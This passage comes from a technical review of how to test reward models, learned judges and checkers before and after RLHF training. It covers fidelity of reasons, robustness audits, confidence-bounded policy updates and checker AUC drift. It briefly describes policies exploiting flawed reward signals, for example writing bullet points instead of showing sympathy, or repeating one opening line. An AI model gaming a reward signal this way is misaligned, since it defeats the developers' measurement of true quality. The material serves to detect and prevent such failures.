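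Shang and colleagues used this analysis to define a harm-aware accuracy, which counts a comparison as wrong only if a rejected response scores at least as high as both the preferred response and the policy's average. They tested it by training four policies on each of 13 reward models, again with ArmoRM as the true reward. It usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. However, its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so choosing a reward model this way would still be unreliable.

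### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

When a judge explains its choices, developers can test the explanations too. Suppose a user writes that a presentation went terribly. One response is comforting and happens to use bullet points, and the other is cold and clinical. The judge may correctly prefer the comforting response but give the wrong reason, that bullet points are easy to scan. This verdict counts as correct in pairwise accuracy, but a policy trained on many like it may learn to write bullet points instead of showing sympathy.

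In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two judges, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, whose accuracies differed by less than one percentage point on each of three benchmarks. They used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with PPO. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy's average score on tests of reasoning, coding and conversation kept improving with Qwen3-14B as the judge, but collapsed with RRM-32B.

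The judges did differ in how often their explanations were right. On HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences with written comments, 59% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had the wrong reasons, compared with 40% for Qwen3-14B. Lai and colleagues define a fidelity score as the share of all comparisons in which both the verdict and the reasons are right. RRM-32B's verdict was right in 74.7% of comparisons, and 41% of those verdicts had the right reasons, so its fidelity score is 30.6%. Qwen3-14B's score is 44.5%.

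To make it possible to check reasons at scale, Gemini-3-Pro wrote a reference explanation for each comparison. On HelpSteer3 it combined human annotators' comments, and on the other two benchmarks it inferred the reasons from the correct verdict. Gemini-3-Pro then picked out the deciding factors in the reference and checked whether the judge had named them. On 53 examples that people also checked, its decisions agreed closely with theirs. The method can still mark down a judge for giving a good reason that isn't in the reference.

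On HelpSteer3, the fidelity score correlated at 0.95 with the average performance of the trained policies, compared with 0.37 for accuracy. The gap was just as wide on the other two benchmarks. But these figures come from only seven judges, six of them versions of Qwen3, and the failure of RRM-32B affects them heavily. Without RRM-32B, the published scores of the other six judges give correlations on HelpSteer3 of about 0.90 for fidelity and 0.81 for accuracy, a much smaller gap.

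Lai and colleagues also trained judges to give better reasons. Training Qwen3-14B on correct verdicts alone raised its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 74.1% to 75.5% but lowered its fidelity to 40.1%. Rewarding it only when both the verdict and the reasons were right raised its fidelity to 54.0%. The policy trained with the judge rewarded for both averaged 61.7, compared with 59.1 for the policy trained with the original judge. The policy trained with the verdict-only judge averaged 59.4, slightly more than with the original judge, despite the verdict-only judge's lower fidelity.

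Judges that give no reasons can also be good training signals. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained judges of five sizes to compare short stories. One version of each judge reasoned before its verdict, and the other only named the better story. A larger judge, trained on Reddit votes, stood in for the true reward. The reasoning judges agreed with it more often at every size, but when the researchers trained policies with online DPO, the answer-only judges produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons.

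That result has several possible explanations. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, and the stand-in for the true reward was an answer-only judge from the same model family, so it may have scored stories much as the other answer-only judges did. When another model compared stories from the two kinds of policy, it picked the one from the policy trained with an answer-only judge in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference. In one of the policies trained with an answer-only judge, 94% of the stories sampled at its highest-rated point opened with the same line.

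Raychev and colleagues compared copies of one reasoning judge saved at different points in its training, which avoids the difference in method. A copy with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later copy with 82.3%. Developers who always keep the most accurate version of a judge may therefore pick the wrong one for training, although this was only one experiment with the same stand-in reward.

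### Changed wording and personal preferences

Training also exposes a signal to prompts and responses that look different from those in a clean test set. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a signal's confidence falls when the wording or format of a comparison changes but its meaning doesn't. Confidence is the Bradley–Terry probability that the preferred response wins. If translating two responses shrinks the gap between their scores from 2 to 1, confidence falls from 88% to 73%, but accuracy doesn't change because the preferred response still scores higher.

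Their audit uses ten kinds of change, five to the prompt, such as typing errors or an irrelevant web link, and five to the responses, such as synonyms, added length or translation. For each kind, they divide the average drop in confidence by the standard deviation of the drops to get an effect size. To check whether chance could explain it, they randomly reverse the signs of the individual drops many times and count how often the result is at least as large as the original.

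Zang and colleagues audited 26 reward models on chat. Translating the responses significantly lowered the confidence of 22 models, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it for 20. ArmoRM, which Razin, Shang and their colleagues used as a stand-in for the true reward, was vulnerable to both changes. Reward models were much more stable on mathematics and code than on chat and safety.

To connect the audit with training, Zang and colleagues chose five reward models with low effect sizes and five with high ones. For each reward model, they used PPO to train one policy with clean prompts and responses and another with altered ones, then had GPT-5 compare the two policies. Policies trained with altered inputs tended to do worse against their clean counterparts when the reward model had a larger effect size, with a rank correlation of −0.88. Choosing reward models from both extremes probably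 makes the relationship look stronger than it would in a random selection. The comparison also measures only how much altered inputs hurt, so a reward model that produced equally poor policies in both conditions would do well on it.

A signal can also be accurate about general quality and still miss what a particular person wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,830 pairs of responses to real users' questions. A language model wrote the chosen response in each pair to satisfy the user's personal criteria and the rejected response to avoid them. Human raters scored the chosen responses between 4.8 and 4.9 out of 5 for personal fit and the rejected ones about 1.5. On factual accuracy, relevance and helpfulness, the gap was much smaller. The chosen responses scored about 4.9 or 5, and the rejected ones scored between 4.3 and 4.7.

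The highest accuracy in any of the three subject areas was 75.9%, from Gemini-3-Flash. Part of the difficulty is that the models had to judge without the user's history, which was left out because simply adding it to the input made them less accurate.

Ma and colleagues then tested whether the benchmark predicts best-of-16 and PPO results, using six reward models and a policy with only 0.5 billion parameters. The rank correlation was 0.26 for best-of-16 and 0.37 for PPO. Two earlier benchmarks of personal preferences did worse, with correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. But a random ordering of six reward models would reach 0.37 or more about a quarter of the time. The benchmark measures something that general accuracy leaves out, but there is little evidence so far that it can help developers choose which reward model to train on.

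### Necessary and sufficient measurements

Only reward variance is strictly necessary. If a signal gives the same score to everything the policy produces for a prompt, the policy gradient for that prompt is zero, however accurate the signal is elsewhere. If the variance is low but not zero, training is possible, though slow.

Accuracy on the policy's own responses is necessary in practice, though not in theory. In the proof by Razin and colleagues, an almost wholly inaccurate signal works because its single high score belongs to a good response. A developer can't arrange that without already knowing which responses are good. Accuracy on a public benchmark is a weaker requirement, useful for ruling out poor reward models before PPO but not for choosing among decent ones.

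The evidence doesn't show that a signal needs good reasons or stable confidence for training on it to work. Answer-only judges give no reasons to check, and a developer who trains only on clean English prompts may not need a signal that works after translation. Both tests can still find weaknesses that accuracy misses, which is especially useful when two signals are equally accurate.

These measurements are not sufficient, even together, because they describe how a signal behaves on responses that exist before training, and training produces new ones. Razin and colleagues got their best prediction by combining accuracy with variance, but they tested only six signals on one small policy, with a single pass through the prompts.

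## Deciding whether to update, and checking the signal afterwards

Training can create failures that no earlier test of the signal can rule out, so a developer also has to test the trained policy. The old policy can stay in use in the meantime. The decision to replace it then depends on how large a measured improvement the developer requires.

### Updating only when a lower bound clears the baseline

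Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, treat this as a statistical test. The user picks a minimum performance, usually that of the current policy, and an acceptable error rate δ, such as 5%. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Put one fifth of the recorded attempts in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. Use the training set to find one promising new policy.
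3. Use the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on that policy's average true reward.
4. If the bound is at least the minimum, return the new policy. Otherwise return "No Solution Found" and keep the old one.

The chance of returning a policy below the minimum is then at most δ.

The same rule works with win rates. Suppose people compare the two policies' answers to 400 prompts, leaving out ties, and prefer the new answer 220 times. The win rate is 55%, with a standard error of √(0.55 × 0.45/400), or about 0.025. The lower end of the 95% confidence interval is 0.55 − 1.96 × 0.025, or about 50.1%, which is just above 50%. With the same win rate over 200 comparisons, the lower end would be 48.1%, and the developer would keep the old policy. With a win rate of 52%, the developer would need about 2,400 comparisons to get the lower end above 50%.

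The algorithm tests only one new policy because each extra test is another chance for a policy to pass by luck. If a developer runs independent tests on ten checkpoints that are no better than the old policy, and each has a 2.5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is about 22%. The developer can avoid this by using one set of prompts to choose a checkpoint and another to test it.

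This caution requires more data. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, the strictest of three ways to calculate the bound never accepted a change with 50 recorded attempts. With 5,000, all three led to an optimal policy. Across the Mountain Car experiments, the algorithm wrongly approved a policy less than 0.6% of the time, although the user had allowed 5%.

### Judging a new policy from old logs

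Thomas and colleagues calculate the bound without running the new policy, which is valuable where a bad policy could do harm. They had introduced the method in *High-Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation* (2015). Off-policy evaluation means estimating one policy's reward from actions that another policy took. It multiplies each logged reward by an importance weight,

w(y) = π_new(y) / π_old(y),

so that actions the new policy would take more often count for more.

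In the three-action example, best-of-4 changes the probabilities from 50%, 30% and 20% to 6%, 35% and 59%, so the weights are about 0.13, 1.16 and 2.95. The weighted rewards average 0.76, the correct value for best-of-4.

Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, because a few samples carry most of the weight. A common measure of this is the effective sample size, n / Σ_y (π_new(y)²/π_old(y)). For best-of-4 the sum is 2.15, so 1,000 logged samples have an effective sample size of about 465. For the policy after one small gradient step, it is about 983. But in a task with many steps, the weights multiply. If an agent makes 200 independent choices of this kind, even that one small gradient step reduces the effective sample size of 1,000 logged tasks to about 33.

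The method fails completely for actions that the old policy never took. *StepCOPS* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2026) gives an example with two actions, where the old policy always takes the first and the new policy would take the second. The logs would be identical whether the second action earns +1 or −1, so no calculation on them can determine which it earns. With returns scaled to lie between 0 and 1, importance weighting in effect counts such actions as earning 0. This errs on the side of rejecting the new policy, and a developer who hopes that training will produce new behavior has to collect new samples to see it.

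### When a learned signal does the testing

Human labels are expensive, so some developers use a model to evaluate the new policy. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harmfulness, then used both to train a language model policy. They ran this policy on held-out prompts and calculated an upper confidence bound on its average cost. If the bound was above the allowed level, the algorithm returned no policy.

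In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the algorithm never returned a policy that exceeded the limit. A method that failed at the allowed rate of 10% would get through 30 trials without a failure about 4% of the time. However, every trained policy passed the test, so these trials don't show how well the test rejects a bad one. The same cost model supplied the scores for training and the test, so if it underrates some kind of harm, training can increase that harm without affecting the test result.

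Shihab and colleagues state the same limit for their method, which tests the worst responses instead of the average. For each candidate policy, they use one set of prompts to propose a floor, a score that fewer than 10% of the policy's responses should fall below. They then check the floors on 2,500 fresh prompts. For a single policy, finding about 9% of responses below the floor would be enough to conclude that the true share is under 10%. Over 500 trials with 24 configurations, the floor for the selected policy was valid 96.4% of the time, compared with the guaranteed 95%. But the guarantee covers only the scores from a fixed panel of model judges, not human judgments of safety.

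*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) builds the judge's error into the acceptance rule:

average gain − sampling uncertainty − judge error ≥ required margin.

The judge error is an upper bound on how much the judge overstates gains. Suppose the measured gain is 6 points, the sampling uncertainty is 2 points, and the judge error is 3 points. Subtracting both from the gain leaves 1 point, so the update fails if the required margin is 2. Testing four times as many prompts would halve the sampling uncertainty and let the same gain pass. Under this rule, the developer can also require that no other measure, such as safety, falls by more than a set amount.

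### Making many updates

If each update has a risk δ of being bad, the chance of at least one bad update in k rounds is at most kδ. Thomas (2017) gives this bound in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, correcting the 2δ in the original paper. For ten updates at 5% each, the bound is 50%. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) makes the test stricter over time by giving round k an error allowance proportional to 1/(k log²(k+1)). The sum of these allowances stays within a fixed limit however many rounds follow.

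Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the share of accepted updates that are worse than a set tolerance. They tested agents that repeatedly revise their own prompts, tools and workflows. When the agents kept every revision that raised a validation score, 45.59% of the accepted revisions were actually inferior. With the statistical test, only 2.78% were, and the agents also improved more overall. Policy updates carry the same risk of mistaking noise for progress, but the rates may differ because these revisions did not change the models' weights.

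The choice of baseline matters too. If each update may lower the score for one kind of task by 2 points relative to the current version, ten accepted updates can lower it by 20. *TAME* (Hamm and Zhang, 2026) compared this rule with ones that use a fixed baseline, either the starting version or the best level reached so far. In experiments on prompt editing, 13 of 30 runs without a fixed baseline lost performance on some category of task while the average rose. None of the 30 runs with either fixed baseline did. The losses occurred in intermediate versions, so testing only the final ones would have missed them.

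### Four stages from scoring to training

A developer can combine these tests with the measurements described earlier and raise the stakes gradually.

| Stage | Effect on users | What to label | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score silently | None | Ordinary responses and the highest-scored ones | Experiments |
| Rank with a cap on N | Different responses, until the developer switches ranking off | Selected responses against ordinary ones | Experiments |
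| Run a short training pilot | None, if the pilot policy isn't released | The pilot policy's responses against those now in use | Judgment |
| Train in full | Every response comes from changed weights | Responses from several checkpoints, with a fresh set for the final test | Experiments for the acceptance test, judgment for the schedule |

In the first stage, the signal scores the responses that users already receive, but nobody acts on the scores. The developer obtains true rewards for a sample and checks the signal's accuracy, highest scores and reward variance. The audits by Zang and colleagues support this stage, since the problems they found in untouched reward models predicted how much altered inputs would hurt policies trained with those models. They also corrected for running many tests. Without a correction, a sound reward model given ten independent tests at the 5% level would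 fail at least one about 40% of the time.

For the second stage, Schweisthal and colleagues developed a way to choose N from logs that record the true reward of only one response per prompt. The importance weight for best-of-N depends only on how a response's score ranks among the policy's responses, so the developer can estimate it by sampling more responses from the policy. A second model predicts the rewards of those samples, and the method uses the logged rewards to correct the model's errors. It then picks the N with the highest lower bound on improvement over a single response. If no bound is above zero, it sets N to 1 and does no ranking.

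Schweisthal and colleagues tested this on GSM8K with OASST, the weak reward model from the earlier experiments. The lower-bound rule chose a harmful N less often than a rule that picked the N with the highest estimated reward. But logs give little information about large N. If every response has a different score, 1,000 logged responses give an effective sample size of about 234 for best-of-8 and about 8 for best-of-256. In one of their simulations, with rewards between 0 and 1, the 95% confidence interval was 0.05 wide at N = 8 and 0.46 wide at N = 256. This is another reason to start with a small N.

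Running a training pilot is a matter of judgment. A pilot can reveal fast failures, such as responses that grow much longer or a true reward that never rises, but it can miss slow ones, so it is more useful for rejecting a signal than for approving one. For example, in the run by Wang and colleagues where later proxy gains brought almost no true improvement, a 50-step pilot would have looked reassuring.

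During full training, the developer needs true-reward labels at several checkpoints, because the best checkpoint may come well before the end. If users already receive ranked responses, the developer should compare the new policy's responses with those, not with single samples from the old policy. The final comparison also needs labels that played no part in training, because a signal no longer gives independent evidence about a policy trained on it. This excludes labels from random checks whose results entered the reward.

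### An auditor for overestimated rewards

Kong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting Imagined Futures*, tried to catch bad scores before they affect a robot policy. They used OpenVLA, an open robot policy, and tasks from LIBERO, which are simulated. For each starting situation, they had a sequence of up to eight commands from the training data and four alternatives produced by the policy. A world model generated a video of each sequence's predicted outcome, and a reward model scored the video.

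A predicted video can show a firm grasp when the actual grasp would slip. The researchers therefore trained a second model, the auditor, on cases where they had both the predicted video and the outcome of running the commands in the simulator. They counted a case as overestimated if, on a scale from 0 to 1, the predicted score was at least 0.58, the score for the actual outcome was at most 0.42, and the gap was at least 0.20. The auditor learned to estimate the risk of overestimation from the reward model's scores and uncertainty, and from simple measures of video quality.

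The highest-scored alternative replaced the existing example only if it scored more than 0.15 higher and the auditor's risk estimate was at most 0.50. The researchers then fine-tuned the policy to imitate the 800 selected examples. The table shows how each selection rule performed on 384 separate test situations and the average success rate of the policies trained with it.

| Rule for replacing the existing example | Replacements | Replacements that were worse | Success after training |
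|---|---|---|---|
| Never replace | 0 | – | 73.25% |
| Highest score | 310 | 219 | 74.23% |
| Highest score, with margin | 186 | 121 | 74.78% |
| Highest score, with margin and auditor | 111 | 59 | 76.25% |

The auditor raised success by about 1.5 percentage points over the margin alone, with gains in all three training runs. Making fewer replacements doesn't fully explain the improvement, because success was only 75.55% when the researchers made the same number of replacements by choosing those with the largest predicted advantage. But even with the auditor, more than half of the replacements were worse than the examples they replaced, and success on one of the four groups of tasks was a percentage point lower than with no replacements.

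The researchers also used the reward model and auditor to choose among recorded attempts by a real robot arm, with five attempts at each of 60 setups. The share of chosen attempts that completed the task without collisions or unnecessary recovery movements rose from 58% to 70%. In one case, the auditor rejected the highest-scoring attempt, which pushed a block across the line but hit an obstacle on the way. The researchers didn't train a policy on the real robot, so the evidence that auditing improves training comes only from simulation. The method also needs many known outcomes. The researchers used 32,000 pairs of predicted videos and simulated outcomes to build and test the two models.

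### Why approval expires

Each of these tests applies to a particular policy, signal and set of prompts. Chittepu and colleagues assume that users will send prompts like those in the test, but note that harmful requests may become more common or users may rephrase them to avoid detection. Kong and colleagues leave open how much new feedback their auditor would need if the models or candidates changed.

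An update changes the policy, which weakens the evidence that justified the update. The new policy may produce responses that the reward model has never seen, and a cap on N chosen for the old policy may be too high for the new one. The signal can also stop being informative if a checker passes nearly all of the new policy's attempts, because the rewards then barely vary. A developer should return to silent scoring after each update, and also after a change to the signal or a shift in what users ask for. How often to repeat the tests under stable conditions is a matter of judgment.

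### When a better policy makes its checker look worse

Retesting a signal on fresh samples can give a misleading result. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) studies tasks in which a response has to meet two requirements and a separate checker scores each one. In its GSM8K experiment, the answer had to be in a box and the number had to be right. A developer might monitor the box checker by its AUC for telling successful responses from failed ones, counting ties as half.

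Some failed responses have no box, and others have a box with a wrong number in it. Let q be the share of failures that do have the box. A perfect box checker always scores a success above a failure without a box, but it gives a success and a boxed wrong answer the same score. Its AUC is therefore

(1 − q) × 1 + q × ½ = 1 − q/2.

Before training, 16% of failures had the box, and a perfect checker for it had an AUC of 0.92. DPO training taught the policy to use the box almost every time, so 96% of the remaining failures had it and the AUC fell to 0.52, barely above chance. The checker was still perfect, and the policy had improved from 30% to 65% correct. In a second task, designing engines that had to be feasible and meet a mass requirement, the AUC of a perfect feasibility checker fell from 0.833 to 0.515.

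A real checker with a low AUC might be fine or might be broken. The general formula is

AUC = (1 − q) × A_own + q × A_cross,

where A_own measures how well the checker separates successes from failures of its own requirement, and A_cross how well it separates successes from the other failures. If q is 0.97, the checker's own requirement accounts for only 3% of the comparisons. An AUC of 0.53 is then compatible with any value of A_own from 0 to 1.

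This AUC can also be higher for the worse of two checkers. On the engine task, a trained feasibility checker had an A_own of 0.966, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. But the trained checker's scores happened to carry a little information about mass, so its A_cross was 0.519, compared with 0.5 for the perfect checker. When q is above 0.64, this advantage outweighs the trained checker's errors on feasibility. At the observed q of 0.97, the trained checker's AUC was 0.532 and the perfect checker's was 0.515. This reversal didn't occur on GSM8K, where the trained checker's A_cross was below 0.5.

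A developer who sees the AUC fall may retrain the checker on new samples. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with a benchmark of programs that process heart signals. One requirement was that a program be valid and stay within limits on time, processor cycles and memory. They retrained two kinds of checker for this requirement on samples from two policies after DPO training, then measured how well the checkers still detected violations in the original policies' programs. The table shows the AUC for this requirement only.

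| Retraining | Llama, neural network | Llama, decision trees | Phi, neural network | Phi, decision trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| New samples, labeled by overall success | 0.883 | 0.567 | 0.908 | 0.519 |
| New samples, labeled by the requirement | 0.999 | 0.765 | 0.994 | 1.000 |
| The same, plus samples from the original policy | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

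Labeling by overall success did the most damage, because it trained the checker to predict something other than the requirement it was meant to check. Correct labels prevented most but not all of the damage. The trained policies now rarely broke the limits, so the new samples contained few or no examples of the violations the checker had to detect. Mixing in an equal number of the original policy's programs restored those examples.

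Retraining the checkers on overall success also made them worse at ranking. When the researchers used the retrained checkers to filter candidates in best-of-16, the share of selected programs that broke the limits rose by 1 to 6 percentage points, and the share of correct answers fell by 2 to 6. Retraining also didn't reliably raise the AUC that had prompted it, which contradicted one of the researchers' six preregistered predictions.

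This evidence comes from small checkers and, for the retraining experiment, one benchmark with a requirement that a program can test exactly. In these experiments, nobody retrained a checker the size of a language model or continued training a policy on a damaged checker. However, a test on short texts with a small word-based classifier gave a similar result. When the classifier's training data included only eight examples that failed its own requirement, adding 80 random examples raised its AUC from 0.545 to 0.550, while adding 80 targeted failures raised it to 0.606.

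Developers can fix this by labeling each requirement separately and testing its checker on a set that still contains failures of that requirement. Finding such failures among a good policy's new samples is slow. At a q of 0.97, a developer would have to label about 1,700 failed responses to find 50 such failures. It is easier to keep labeled failures from earlier policies and use them in every later test and retraining. Fresh samples are still necessary, because old failures can't show whether the new policy breaks the requirement in a way the checker doesn't recognize.
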